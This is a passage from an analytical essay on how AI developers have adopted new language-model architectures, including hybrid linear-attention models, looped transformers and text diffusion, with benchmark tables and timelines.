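The hybrid did worse on short texts and better on long ones. At 64,000 tokens it led by 14 points, but only 6 of those can be attributed to the architecture alone.

Architectures with similar average scores can also have different weaknesses. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared how well Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid predicted each token of the same texts. In prose, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9 per cent more probability than Olmo 3 did when the token was part of a content word, such as a noun, and 2.4 per cent more when it was part of a function word, such as "of". This advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated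 an earlier phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, while Olmo 3 was better at choosing the right closing bracket.

Post-training was less successful. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that after the standard Olmo 3 recipe, the hybrid was better on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Existing software also produced numerical errors, and the settings that prevented them slowed text generation so much that reinforcement learning took more computation than with Olmo 3, when it had been expected to take less. Better software could reverse this.

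Moonshot's results are more favourable. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters beat full attention when both were trained the same way, including in reinforcement learning. The hybrid needed up to 75 per cent less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but that figure includes gains from better data, training and experts as well as the new attention.

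### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Mamba appeared in December 2023, at about the same time as the early hybrid StripedHyena. According to Interconnects, these first models were difficult to implement and disappointing at larger scale. Google DeepMind published its own hybrid, Griffin, within months, so at least one leading laboratory was exploring the idea early. AI21 Labs released a hybrid with 398 billion parameters in August 2024. MiniMax released one in January 2025, then went back to full attention.

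The second wave was much faster. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, IBM's Granite 4, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano all came out in the last four months of 2025. In February 2026 Alibaba used the hybrid design for Qwen3.5, which Raschka takes as a sign that the design had moved from a side project to the main line. Moonshot went from a 48-billion-parameter test model to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in less than nine months.

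Much of what happened between the two waves was improvement in the layers themselves. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024. Alibaba released a model that used it nine months later and adopted it for its main line after fourteen. Merrill and colleagues' experiments suggest why developers might have turned down the older version. They measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answers, so lower is better:

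| Model size | Full attention | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.799 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.669 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid beat full attention at the six smaller sizes and lost at the largest. A developer who saw that result in 2024 could reasonably have decided to wait. The result isn't conclusive, because the experiment used Mamba-2 in a slightly unusual way and Nvidia has built large hybrids with it.

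### The rankings, and what the best open models use

The survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, by Alexander Fichtl and colleagues, found that as recently as 2 October 2025, no known alternative to the standard transformer was in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models. The only alternative in the top thirty of any ranking was MiniMax's hybrid, on the web-development ranking.

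A May 2026 update to the survey found several newer designs among the top five for web development and the top twenty for text. But it now counted models that mix full attention with sparse attention or attention to nearby tokens, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4, which are smaller changes than adding linear layers. On 16 July, Kimi K3 took first place for web development, ahead of every closed model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Three-quarters of its layers are linear, so a hybrid had clearly reached the top, nine and a half months after the original survey found none in the top ten. That ranking covered only web development, and Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

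The strongest open-weight models don't all use linear layers. *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* named five at the top in October, too close together to rank reliably. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, lists the attention used in Kimi K3 and in earlier or smaller relatives of the other four:

| Model in the top five | Model listed | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Same | Linear layers and full attention |
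| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Linear layers and sparse attention |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Compressed and sparse attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Nearby tokens in some layers, full attention in others |
| Step 5 Preview | Step 3.5 Flash | Nearby tokens in some layers, full attention in others |

The newer models may differ from their relatives, especially Step 5, but none of the designs listed uses full attention in every layer.

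Of the 101 models in Raschka's collection, 21 combine attention with linear, state-space or similar recurrent layers, and one has no attention at all. That is a much smaller proportion than in Tan and colleagues' sample, partly because this count leaves out models that only add attention to nearby tokens and because the collection includes older models. There may have been another reversal at IBM, which used Mamba layers in Granite 4, because the collection lists Granite 4.1 30B only under ordinary attention.

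Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, has no full-attention layers. It keeps K3's 69 linear layers and replaces the other 24, which used full attention, with sparse attention that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model can still look up any earlier token. Moonshot removed full attention in two steps, each of which kept most of the previous model's design.

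### Looped transformers: an old idea at OpenAI

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, has 22 layers and uses them twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but requires half as many layer weights. Researchers, most of them at Google, published a version of the idea in 2018.

The Information reported that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra (described in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design, but several of its researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, though he attributes most of the model's improvement to better training and data.

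The benefit seems modest. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. But Raschka reports that researchers estimated a saving of only 7 to 18 per cent in training when they compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters, computation per token and memory for earlier tokens. In another study he describes, the ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, while at larger sizes a version that varied the number of loops for each token often did better.

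If the report is right, one leading developer changed its architecture before any other leading developer is known to have done so, and outsiders learned of it through a leak.

### Text diffusion has not caught on

A text diffusion model, such as Inception's, learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens, much as BERT did, but with any share of the text hidden, up to all of it. It could write 1,000 tokens in 50 steps of 20 tokens each, instead of 1,000 steps of one.

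This faster method can introduce errors because the model chooses the tokens within a round separately. If a sentence could mention either New York or Los Angeles, the model might write "New Angeles". Later rounds can correct such mistakes only if the method allows changes to tokens already chosen. In the simplest version, the model also processes the whole passage in every round, so it does about 50 times as much arithmetic as a model that writes one token at a time and stores its earlier work. When a chip serves a single user, most of its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, so they can do this extra work. A large provider already keeps them busier by serving many users at once, so it has less to gain from the method.

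Google researchers tried diffusion on text in 2021, and Stanford researchers published another version the next year. Inception released a commercial model in February 2025, and Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, three months later. No leading developer is known to have built its main model this way. Lack of awareness can't be the reason, since Google, a leading developer, has tested the method in public.

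### Size of the change and who moved first

Larger changes did not take longer to reach the leading laboratories. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers was the largest change in the table and took two years, while mixture-of-experts changed one component and took eight years.

The size of the gain fits the record better. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching to transformers cut computation by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023's models. Olmo Hybrid's gain was a factor of 1.5 to 2, and looping's is 1.07 to 1.22. Reasoning training also brought large gains, and it spread fastest. Mixture-of-experts is the exception, perhaps because its saving, though large, was hard to obtain. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, but it means slow adoption of a small improvement is weak evidence of lock-in.

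Leaders moved first on the transformer, mixture-of-experts and reasoning, and apparently on looping, while challengers moved first on hybrids, at least in public. Hybrids are especially useful to developers short of chips and memory, as many of the challengers were. Challengers also released most of the early commercial or open text diffusion models, and they did much to spread mixture-of-experts after Google had shown that it worked at scale. This record is more consistent with leaders moving quickly when a method makes their best model clearly better, and with challengers having more reason to take risks for efficiency. It gives little support to the idea that leaders generally wait for newcomers to prove a method.

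### What the record can't show

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the closed models. Interconnects put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed developers was using recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this a total guess. If one of them adopted hybrid models in 2025, the leaders weren't behind Alibaba and Moonshot.

The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. If we count from 2020, when researchers published linear attention, Alibaba took more than five years rather than two to adopt hybrids for its main models. The idea behind mixture-of-experts goes back to 1991.

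Most methods that nobody adopted have no date to put in a table. Some failed because they were worse, but others may have needed one more improvement, as Mamba's successors did, but never got it. Averaging only the successes would therefore make the field look quicker than it is.

The current AI industry also can't be compared with a less concentrated one, because none exists. The closest comparison is the field before 2012, when many independent university groups took decades to accept neural networks, but those groups also had far slower chips and much less data.
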